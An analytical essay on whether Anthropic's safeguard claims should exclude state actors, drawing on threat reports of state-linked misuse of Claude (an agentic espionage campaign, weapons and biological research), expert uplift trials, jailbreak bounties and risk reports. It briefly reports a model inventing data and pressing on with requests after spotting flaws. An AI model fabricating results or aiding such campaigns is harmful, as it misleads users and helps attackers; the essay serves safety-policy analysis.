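Anthropic says that intent is now the main difference between state-sponsored groups and smaller criminal ones. This works in hacking cases because investigators can often infer an actor's purpose from its victims. But in the biology part of the same report, Anthropic says that a user's intent cannot be reliably identified in highly technical work with both good and bad uses. Biology is also the field where Anthropic's framework contains its clearest promises about misuse. If the framework depends on telling users apart, skill and intent can therefore both fail as signs where the framework most relies on them.

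### Scope as a measure of capacity

A critic could argue from this that defining the security standard's scope by type of attacker is meaningless, because Anthropic can't check who an intruder works for before deciding whether the standard applies. If the company responds to every intruder in the same way, excluding states has no practical effect, and if it intends to respond to states differently, it often can't tell which intruders work for them.

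The reply is that scope describes the capacity a company tests its safeguards against, and the company can run those tests without identifying a real user. A manufacturer can rate a safe to resist one person with hand tools for thirty minutes, and the rating is accurate whoever that person is. The red-teaming criterion in version 2.2 works this way, since Anthropic asked for tests that reflect attackers with realistic access and resources. RAND's security levels classify protection against theft by the attacker's capacity in the same way.

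I think this reply succeeds against the claim that the scope is empty, but it suits some of Anthropic's wording better than the rest.

 

In version 3.4, Anthropic refers to "individual users and relatively small teams" and to a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. These descriptions specify capacity, and a company could hire such a team. The list in version 2.2 mixed capacity with identity and purpose. "Corporate espionage team" describes a job, and "specifically target us" describes an aim. A tester can imitate a budget or a technique, but has no separate way to imitate being state-sponsored once the money and skills are the same.

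The reply also creates a duty to keep the labels up to date. If "small team" stands for a capacity, then by Anthropic's own evidence that capacity has grown, because individuals now run campaigns that used to need many skilled operators. Testers who realistically represented a small team in May 2025 would need current AI tools to do so in September 2026. Version 2.2 partly provided for this by requiring Anthropic to reapprove its safeguards at least once a year and to plan for revising its picture of the threats. But neither version states how much AI help the in-scope attackers are supposed to have, so a reader can't tell whether a claim about individuals and small teams refers to what they could do last year or what they can do now.

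### How much of the charge survives

The charge that the documents contradict each other is mostly wrong. Anthropic did not, in any of these cases, declare an actor out of scope for the activity it later caught that actor carrying out. The charge also relies on the premise that a company has a single set of adversaries, which is not true in general. A company can reasonably plan for a novice when it designs a biological classifier and for a criminal syndicate when it protects its weights, and then report that it banned a police analyst. Anthropic bears some responsibility for the confusion, because "non-state adversaries" was a careless summary of its own list.

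It is harder to dismiss the more modest premise that a company should change the assumptions in its framework based on what it learns from its investigations. The Alibaba campaign shows that large organisations will put great effort into getting Claude's abilities, which makes an attempt to steal the weights more plausible. GTG-10007 suggests that more private groups may be able to make such an attempt than version 2.2 allowed for. The biological cases show state-supported experts working in an area where Anthropic had designed its classifier with novices in mind.

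Anthropic justified the exclusion in version 2.2 by saying that a stolen model would not meaningfully increase states' ability to do harm. The threat reports count against that claim only if they show that states gained something substantial from using Claude. Evidence that states want the models is not enough by itself, since Anthropic never said that states would not try to steal one.

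## Whether state actors gain little from the models

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic put targeted state programs out of scope because it expected a stolen model to add little to the harm they could already do. The argument behind that expectation is simple:

1. A capable state already has experts, money and working programs.
2. Uplift is the difference between what an actor can do with the model and what it can do without it.
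3. Uplift to a capable state is therefore small.

The industry makes a more cautious version of the argument about hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that highly skilled, well-resourced groups "may receive less immediate value" from AI tools but could still do great harm. It notes that frameworks mostly focus on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss thresholds for skilled ones.

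### Whether the conclusion follows

The people who do a particular job for a large state may lack expertise that the state has elsewhere. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese operator who did not know Arabic and used Claude to approach possible informants in Syria. China has many Arabic speakers, but apparently none was working on this operation.

Uplift also depends on what a state could do without Claude, and a state that loses access can still use other models. The Chinese researcher who built software for attacking air defences also connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. For this researcher, Claude's contribution is only its advantage over the next best model. That advantage was probably worth something, since many state-linked users went to the trouble of hiding their location to reach Claude.

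The bigger problem is an unstated assumption that the model supplies the same thing as the state's own experts. Suppose an actor can achieve e alone and the model can supply m. If the model only replaces expertise, the actor ends up with whichever is larger, and the uplift is

max(e, m) − e

This is zero for any actor at least as good as the model. But if the model multiplies what the actor can do by a factor k, the uplift is

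(k − 1) × e

If a model multiplies an actor's output, more capable actors gain more. With a model that doubles output, a gang that carries out two intrusions a year can carry out two more, while an agency that carries out 200 can carry out 200 more.

Models probably supply state actors with both knowledge and labor. Advice on writing a phishing email duplicates knowledge that every intelligence service has, but an agent that searches stolen files all night does work that even a good service may not have enough people to do. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If staff time had been the only limit, the same people could have run five to ten times as many campaigns with Claude as without it. The real gain was presumably smaller, because the group also had to build the system and check Claude's output for false claims.

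Where a rich state can easily find recruits and is in no hurry, it is reasonable to argue that a model only saves it the money it would spend on hiring more hackers. The argument is weaker where skilled people are scarce, and it fails where speed is the advantage, such as when attackers must change their malware before defenders learn to recognise it.

How much the models help a state also depends on the type of harm. In espionage, each additional victim adds to the damage. A state that wants a weapon of mass destruction needs one working design and the means to produce it, so doing the desk work faster may not help much. The low-uplift argument could be right about weapons and wrong about hacking, so the evidence for each has to be judged separately.

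### What Microsoft and OpenAI found in 2024

The joint disclosure of February 2024 gave the public its first detailed look at how state hackers used these models. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the companies described five groups whose accounts they had closed:

- Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging.
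- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on the country and drafted text that it probably meant to use in phishing.
- Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, wrote phishing emails and looked for ways to get past antivirus software.
- Charcoal Typhoon, from China, researched companies and security tools and debugged scripts.
- Salmon Typhoon, also from China, translated technical papers and used the model much like a search engine. The model refused when it asked for help with apparently malicious code.

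Microsoft concluded that the groups were using AI as "another productivity tool". It had seen no significant attacks using the models and no particularly novel techniques. OpenAI said this agreed with its earlier tests, in which GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public non-AI tools already made possible.

The tests and the observed use agreed, which supports the low-uplift argument fairly well for hacking with the models of that time. The evidence is incomplete, because Microsoft started from infrastructure that it already associated with known groups and could have missed more careful ones. It is also weak evidence about current models, since the 2024 groups mostly asked for information and small pieces of code, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude run the attack tools itself.

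OpenAI also wrote that state-affiliated groups can pose "unique risks" because they may have advanced technology, money and skilled staff. In the argument that state actors gain little from the models, the same resources are a reason to worry less. Both views can be right, because a group that gains little from a model may still be its most dangerous user.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Two years later, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only banned accounts with enough detail to match the users' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Users who did little before the ban, or hid their work well, were presumably less likely to be included.

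Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three elements: how dangerous the user appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues added the elements because multiplying them, as traditional risk formulas do, would make the total zero whenever any one element was zero. Working malware, for example, still scores even if there is no sign that anyone has used it. They acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

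The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers say better detection may explain part of the increase, but it could explain all of it. The share would have risen by the same amount if the mix of users had stayed the same and Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at finding the riskier ones relative to the rest. The researchers also point to a shift towards work inside victims' networks, such as an 8.9% increase in searches for user accounts. This makes a real change more likely, but better detection could have affected those figures too.

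Guru and colleagues conclude that the users who get the most uplift are not necessarily the most skilled, which is the study's most relevant result for the low-uplift argument. They removed technical sophistication from the score and found that its correlation with the remainder was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

This result does not support the low-uplift argument, since one might expect a negative correlation if skilled attackers gained much less than others. It does not refute the argument either, because the rest of the score includes impact, and skilled attackers would probably do more damage than others even without AI. They could therefore score high on impact even if the model contributed little.

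The study also does not measure uplift to states. Guru and colleagues do not separate state-linked accounts from the others or compare what people did with Claude to what the same people could have done without it. A state hacker could score highly because of a dangerous profile and important victims, even if the model saved the hacker only a few hours.

The one state-linked case that the study discusses in detail, GTG-1002, suggests that a state might gain from having the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Its distinguishing feature was the software around Claude that made this possible. It received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 catalogued techniques and some low-risk accounts used more. Most accounts used Claude for preparation, and 67% used it to develop malware, which a capable state can already do. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move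 from one computer to others inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Building such software takes engineering skill, so a well-staffed service may initially gain more than an amateur. That advantage may not last, since, according to Anthropic, publicly available tools such as PentAGI now provide much of the same structure to anyone who downloads them.

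### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's September 2026 criteria of speed, scale and depth are a better test of what state actors gain from a model than whether they learned anything new from it. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 already knew how to write malware and steal mail, but it could still gain speed, scale and depth.

The group worked faster because its agents rebuilt malware that had been detected without waiting for a programmer. Its platform for stealing cloud email reached at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also reverse-engineered a stolen drone vision system in several days, and so learned more than it would have from the files alone.

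Anthropic does not report how long these tasks took the group, or how many victims it could manage, before it had AI. So the case shows that a skilled state-linked group used Claude throughout its work, but not how much this improved the results. Anthropic also qualifies its broader conclusion that attackers can now adapt faster than defenders with "at least in theory".

In the conventional weapons cases, Anthropic says the developers using Claude also had prior expertise in the weapons hardware and firmware for which they wrote software. The Chinese user working on an anti-torpedo system produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and used its criticisms to improve the next version. Anthropic says this shortened the usual human review but does not say by how much. Anthropic's researchers have also developed tests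 of weapons engineering and of finding people from fragments of information, and they report that the models have improved consistently on simulated tasks.

Surveillance may be where states have the most to gain from cheaper labour. A government can already read one dissident's posts, but it needs far more staff to read everyone's. The Chinese office that used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month already employed investigators who were skilled enough for the work.

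### State links in the biological cases

None of this shows how much a state weapons program gains from the models. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report are more relevant, and four of them have a stated link to a government or military institution.

| Research | Reported state link | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Classifier blocked the grant application; Claude later edited research outputs |
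| Bird flu | None stated beyond a "credible institutional context" | Study design, data analysis and editing, using weaker models |
| Smallpox family | State-associated laboratory | A complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design |
| Venoms | State-supported research program | An atlas of venom molecules and software for optimising them |
| Toxins | National public research program | Computational redesign of toxins and help with progress reports |

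A state link does not prove that there is a weapons program, but a program can exist even when its researchers sincerely believe their work is peaceful. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

Claude's help ranged from editing to substantial research. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical, and said a more capable model would have provided much more. The smallpox-family application proposed work on weakening a virus, and a quickly written application is far from a finished experiment. The venom and toxin cases are more significant because Claude helped with the research itself.

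The five cases show that trained scientists in state-supported institutions find the models useful, which counts against any claim that experts gain nothing from them. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude is about to cause a biological attack. Anthropic's tests of its own models give more direct evidence on whether a weapons program would gain enough to matter.

### What Anthropic's tests of experts found

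Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports pre-release tests of the model underlying both. The two share weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 is available only to a few vetted partners. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

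These two judgements are compatible because the CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. A state that has such specialists could still use a model below the threshold to work faster. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing a novel biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. So capable states could gain more than a little from such a model.

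The strongest evidence came from a planning exercise with a harmless goal, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist had beaten all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

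Outside graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI. The teams took the equivalent of two eight-hour days, so the estimated speed-up is about 36 times. But only six teams took part, and all of them used a model, so the time without AI was not measured. The exercise also covered only planning. If planning takes a tenth of the time in a weapons program and the rest stays the same, making planning 36 times faster shortens the whole program by just under 10%.

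The results suggest that the models could bring a state with competent biologists but no leading specialists closer to the capability of one that has them, while a state that already has such specialists would learn less but could still save time.

Other tests suggest that people with more expertise get more from the model. In a chemical weapons trial, seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model showed significant uplift, and Anthropic found that the model gave more help to people with more expertise and more skill at using it. This multiplying effect is missing from the low-uplift argument, though the sample was again small.

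In a biological trial, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of an attack plan, but close examination found critical gaps in every plan. The model invented data, gave overly optimistic answers and often continued with requests after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also cited weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement as the main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2.

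These weaknesses limit a state less than they limit a novice, because the state's experts can correct many of the errors. The model's lack of original ideas is more of an obstacle, since an advanced program already knows most of what the model can draw from published work. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It also gives less weight to impressive test results because AI often performs worse in practice.

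On wording alone, Mythos 5 might have crossed CBRN-4, Anthropic's 2025 threshold for help to state weapons programs. Anthropic defined it partly as "substantially accelerating existing processes" in moderately resourced programs with expert teams, and it now says Mythos 5 can probably do something close to that. The newer threshold depends much more on whether a model can replace specialists. The tests do not prove that Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold, because none of them involved a real state program. But version 2.2 excluded states on the grounds that models were well short of CBRN-4, and Anthropic could no longer easily say that of Mythos 5.

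Anthropic's judgements of later models are no clearer about states. In July 2026, Anthropic again placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2, and in September it said the same of Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Both judgements are about whether the models can replace specialists, so they don't measure how much faster a state team could work.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, checks Anthropic's reasoning using public evidence and adds no new measurements. It agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The reviewers say that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three judging help with chemical weapons, and that one automated test may have given the model too little computing time to show its full ability. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment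 of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outside groups a version of the model to test for other risks.

### Where the premise holds

The claim that states gain little from the models is strongest for known chemical and biological weapons in states that already have the expertise to make them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could save experts substantial time, but knowledge is probably not the main obstacle for a state that has made such weapons before, and a model cannot produce or test the materials. The claim is weaker for a state with money and trained scientists but no previous program. These tests did not cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

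The claim that state actors gain little from the models has weakened considerably for novel biological weapons. The best evidence against it is Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors, which a company trying to play down the risk would be unlikely to say. The size of that help remains uncertain because the evidence comes from short exercises on paper.

The premise that state actors gain little from models now looks wrong as a general claim about cyber operations. It fitted the limited ways they used models in 2024, but state-linked groups have since given models work that would otherwise take skilled people many hours. How much this has increased the damage is unknown, because neither Anthropic's scores nor its case studies include a comparison without AI. Much the same is true of surveillance and conventional weapons, where the cases show that models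 saved labour but not how much.

A better test would give experienced operators or scientists the same realistic task and randomly assign some of them a frontier model. The others would get the best alternative models, since a state would have those too. The test would measure how long the task takes and how often people succeed, and would use harmless tasks for biology. None of the evaluations reported here made that comparison with a state team. Until one does, a developer can say that it expects states to gain little from a particular model, but it can't treat states' expertise as proof of that.

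## What a safeguard claim covers when states are left out

A developer that can't show that states gain little from its model can still make an honest safeguard claim about other actors. The value of that claim depends on how much of the danger comes from those actors and on whether readers can tell whom the claim covers.

### The full form of a claim

A complete safeguard claim states which measures work against which attackers, what harm those attackers seek, and how strong the protection is. Anthropic gave all four parts for theft when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, which were intended to make the company "highly protected" against theft of the model weights by the groups that version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy put in scope.

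For misuse, a reader has to piece the claim together from several places. The main measure was a set of classifiers, which at launch covered only biological weapons. The red-teaming criterion required that attackers be highly unlikely to get consistent help. Anthropic described those attackers most clearly in a post nine months later, where it wrote that the deployment standard was mainly concerned with people who have "relatively modest resources and expertise". The combined claim is roughly that classifiers make it highly unlikely that such people can consistently get Claude's help with biological weapons. This is much narrower than a claim that Claude is protected against misuse for weapons.

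### When the attackers drop out

NBC DFW, a Texas news outlet, reported in Anthropic's own words that the new controls were to "limit the risk of Claude being misused" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The quotation includes the harm and a modest degree of protection, but not which attackers the controls are meant to stop. Elsewhere in its announcement, Anthropic described the ASL-3 standard as "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers", and applied this description to both misuse and theft.

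The short version contains nothing false, but someone who reads only that version will probably assume that the controls address whoever is most able to build such weapons, and many people would say that is states.

Anthropic's own descriptions of its protection against theft also vary:

| Text | Attackers | Degree of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2 of the policy, May 2025 | Excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic | "Highly protected" |
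| Anthropic's report on implementing ASL-3, May 2025 | Excludes "nation-state attackers", but includes undifferentiated attacks by state-sponsored groups | "Highly protected" |
| Anthropic's web announcement, May 2025 | "Sophisticated non-state actors" | Controls "primarily" aimed at them |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, February 2026, description of ASL-3 | "Most attackers" | "Highly protected" |
| The same Risk Report, section on model weights | Most attackers, excluding sophisticated insiders and anyone with nation-state backing | Theft would be "difficult" |

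"Most attackers" is accurate in both Risk Report entries, but it describes the number of attackers, not how much damage each could do. If nearly all attackers are amateurs and criminals, a company can protect itself against most attackers and still make a claim that doesn't cover most of the danger.

A safeguard claim can also have gaps because a measure is not running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The main safeguard was therefore missing on that route for every kind of attacker, including those the claim covered, and not just for states.

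### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how much an exclusion can matter. Suppose non-state attackers make 950 attempts in a year to cause serious harm with a model. Despite the safeguards, 1% of these attempts succeed, and each success does one unit of harm. States make only 50 attempts, but 20% succeed, and each success does five units of harm.

- Non-state harm: 950 × 0.01 × 1 = 9.5 units
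- State harm: 50 × 0.20 × 5 = 50 units

The developer can truthfully say that its claim covers 95% of attempts and that its safeguards stop 99% of those. But 59.5 units of harm remain, and only 9.5 of them (16%) come from attackers the claim covers.

This calculation assumes that the model is responsible for all the harm. States would do some of it anyway, with their own experts and tools. If the model is responsible for a share u of the state harm, the part of the remaining harm that the claim covers is

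9.5 / (9.5 + 50u)

| Model's share of the state harm (u) | State harm due to the model | Part of the harm that the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 units | 16% |
| 50% | 25 units | 28% |
| 19% | 9.5 units | 50% |
| 10% | 5 units | 66% |
| 0% | 0 units | 100% |

The case for excluding states therefore depends on the premise that the model gives them no uplift. If that is true, the claim still covers all the harm that the model causes, but if their uplift is 19%, half of that harm is outside the claim.

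The example also shows why "little uplift" is too imprecise a reason, since a small addition to a very large harm can still be large. A tenth of the state harm is five units, more than half of all the harm that non-state attackers do, but a developer might think that a model responsible for that tenth does not "meaningfully increase" what states can do.

The break-even point depends on the other numbers. If states made 100 attempts instead of 50, a model responsible for 9.5% of their harm would do as much damage through states as through everyone else. The break-even point would also be 9.5% if states made 50 attempts but the model were responsible for only half of the non-state harm. Nobody outside the developers knows the real values, and the developers probably know only some of them.

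### How a safety case depends on the attacker

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons is one example, and each step of it depends on who the attacker is.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reasons that making a biological weapon takes months, so a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get past the safeguards for that long, the attacker would need a universal jailbreak that doesn't make the answers worse, so Anthropic directs most of its effort at these. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new one and has them test the classifiers with eight harmful questions about biology. Anthropic reasoned the same way in its May 2025 report on its deployment safeguards, where it based its choice of classifiers on the attacker's need for guidance.

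The argument is sensible if the attacker is a non-expert, but weaker if the attacker is a virologist in a state laboratory, who may need an answer to only one hard question and can tell when a jailbroken model answers it badly. A jailbreak that works briefly, or on a few topics, might be enough. Anthropic admits that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations gave attackers significant help, although it was writing about non-experts.

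If a safety case leaves out state actors, finding state researchers using the model does not refute it, because the developer never claimed that its safeguards would stop them. The developer should still treat the finding as relevant.

At a minimum, the developer should use the finding to estimate residual risk. In the invented example, that estimate depends partly on the number of state attempts, and threat investigators are the people most likely to have evidence about it. Anthropic linked roughly 35 research efforts to adversarial state institutions. That figure is a starting point, but it is not a count of attempts at harm, and it doesn't cover every state effort.

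If an excluded group got substantial help, the developer should also retest the premise that such groups gain little. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to keep its understanding of the threats up to date. Anthropic said in a footnote to its implementation report that it would keep reassessing the number of potential attackers and how long they need access to a model, partly by monitoring traffic on its platforms. A retest would need experts like those found in the investigation, because a trial with novices can't measure how much a state laboratory would gain.

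If the premise fails the retest, the developer has to widen the scope of its claim or admit to a larger residual risk. Anthropic has taken part of this step by launching recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research questions. To make a wider claim, Anthropic would also have to test these stronger safeguards against a team as capable as those in its threat report and say how well they held.

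The weight a case deserves also depends on who describes it. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed Anthropic's September threat report before its release. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he described the biological cases as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic did not make that claim. A careful safety case would include an estimate of the residual risk under both readings. If the two estimates lead to different conclusions, the question the developer most needs to answer is whether a state was involved.

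### What Risk Reports do with threat evidence

This work belongs in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which were introduced in version 3.0 of its policy and come out every three to six months. For each type of threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards, in absolute terms and not only relative to other companies' models. It must also include any other considerations material to the analysis, and evidence that state-supported scientists use Claude for dangerous research would seem to qualify.

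Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists "threat intelligence" among the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, meaning outside companies that search the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen API keys. The public list of safeguards does not include the work of Anthropic's own Threat Intelligence team, which had published three reports by then, though Anthropic redacted one item from the list for public safety.

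Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". That conclusion doesn't mention attackers, and the security measures may not stop thieves with nation-state backing, so it is unclear whether "very low" includes the risk from those thieves. It might, if Anthropic thinks that a state would gain little from the weights or would be unlikely to misuse them, but then the conclusion depends on the uplift premise, and the report should make that explicit beside the estimate.

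Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. It had discovered the chikungunya and bird flu cases in May, within that period. An assessment of biological risk should account for them, even if the public details had to wait for the threat report in September.

Most state-linked cases would have no obvious place in a Risk Report, because they do not concern weapons of mass destruction. The August report covers autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that a cyber attack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic needs to address the subject in practice. He is right at least as far as evidence from threat reports is concerned, because Anthropic can learn a great deal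 about Russian and Chinese hackers without having to change the conclusions of any Risk Report.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish reports on individual models, but neither has a list of excluded attackers in its framework that it could revisit in those reports. If OpenAI reports a result for experts, a reader can't tell whether those experts are meant to represent government scientists.

In February 2024, OpenAI compared state hackers' activity with its tests of GPT-4, but it published the comparison in a threat report. Such a comparison would be more useful in a model report, where it could affect the decision to release the model.

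### Three defences of the exclusion

The best defence of Anthropic's old list is that the company openly stated which actors its security standard did not cover, which gave outsiders something definite to criticise. If critics treat a stated limit as an admission of fault and ignore companies that state none, developers will learn to be vague.

That is a good reason to prefer version 2.2 to a framework that doesn't say which attackers it excludes. But a list of excluded attackers does not show how much danger they pose. In the invented example, the same sentence excluding states could accompany a claim that covers 16% of the harm or one that covers all of it. A limit stated only in the full text also does little good if most people read only the announcement.

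Another defence is that safeguards built for criminals and novices also hinder states. The chikungunya and bird flu cases show that some do. For security, Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are very large, a low limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second, for example, would take more than eleven days. The limit applies to any thief, although a state may be better at hiding a slow theft or getting around the control.

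This benefit could be large. If the states in the invented example would have succeeded in 40% of their attempts without the safeguards, instead of 20%, then the safeguards prevented 50 units of state harm, more than five times what non-state attackers still do. But a developer can't claim such a benefit without measuring it. The effect is also uneven, since the same classifiers did little to impede the venom and toxin researchers. A developer that wants credit for hindering states should make a separate claim, with its own evidence and probably a lower degree of protection.

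The remaining defence of leaving states out is that any one company may be unable to protect fully against them. Anthropic has said this about misuse, and it is plausible for theft too, since RAND's highest level assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion. If so, it would be unreasonable to demand that a company promise full protection. For safety across the industry, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

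However, this is a different reason from the one in version 2.2. Excluding states leaves little residual risk if they gain little from a model, but a great deal if they gain a lot and the company can't stop them. If a developer moves from the first reason to the second without saying so, the exclusion stays the same but becomes a warning instead of a reassurance. Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports suggest it should be open about such a change, since they require it to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models pose similar ones.

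A company's inability to protect a model against states also depends partly on its effort. Anthropic built an automated system to meet its goal for finding jailbreaks, and compared it with the results of its bug bounties on biological classifiers between April and September 2026. Such a system can't prove that the safeguards would withstand a state, but it can give the company a better basis for estimating the residual risk. A company that can't protect a model against states can also restrict access to it or delay its release.

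### What a developer could publish

A developer could reconcile its framework and its threat reports without promising to stop every state or revealing how it catches them. It could publish:

- The attackers in every safeguard claim, including the version in the announcement.
- The reason for each exclusion, such as low uplift or inability to stop the attacker, and the date of the last test of that reason.
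- A range for the residual risk from excluded attackers, with the assumptions behind it.
- The number of state-linked cases found in each risk category since the last report, and how many of those users the safeguards stopped before they got help. The count would be incomplete, for the reasons that apply to all counts of disruptions.
- Separate test results for a well-resourced expert team.
- The kind of finding that would lead it to retest an exclusion or widen its scope.

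Some of this would help attackers if it were too detailed. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive Risk Reports with almost nothing removed, but this review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. Anthropic could get around the problem by extending the review to the evidence on excluded attackers and having the reviewers say publicly whether that evidence supports the estimate.

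For biological misuse, a short public version of the claim might read: "Our classifiers make it highly unlikely that people with basic training can get sustained help with known biological weapons. We do not claim that they stop expert teams working for states. Since our last report, we have found several such teams, and our safeguards stopped some of them. We last tested in June how much such a team gains from the model. Our estimate of the remaining risk includes the risk from these teams."
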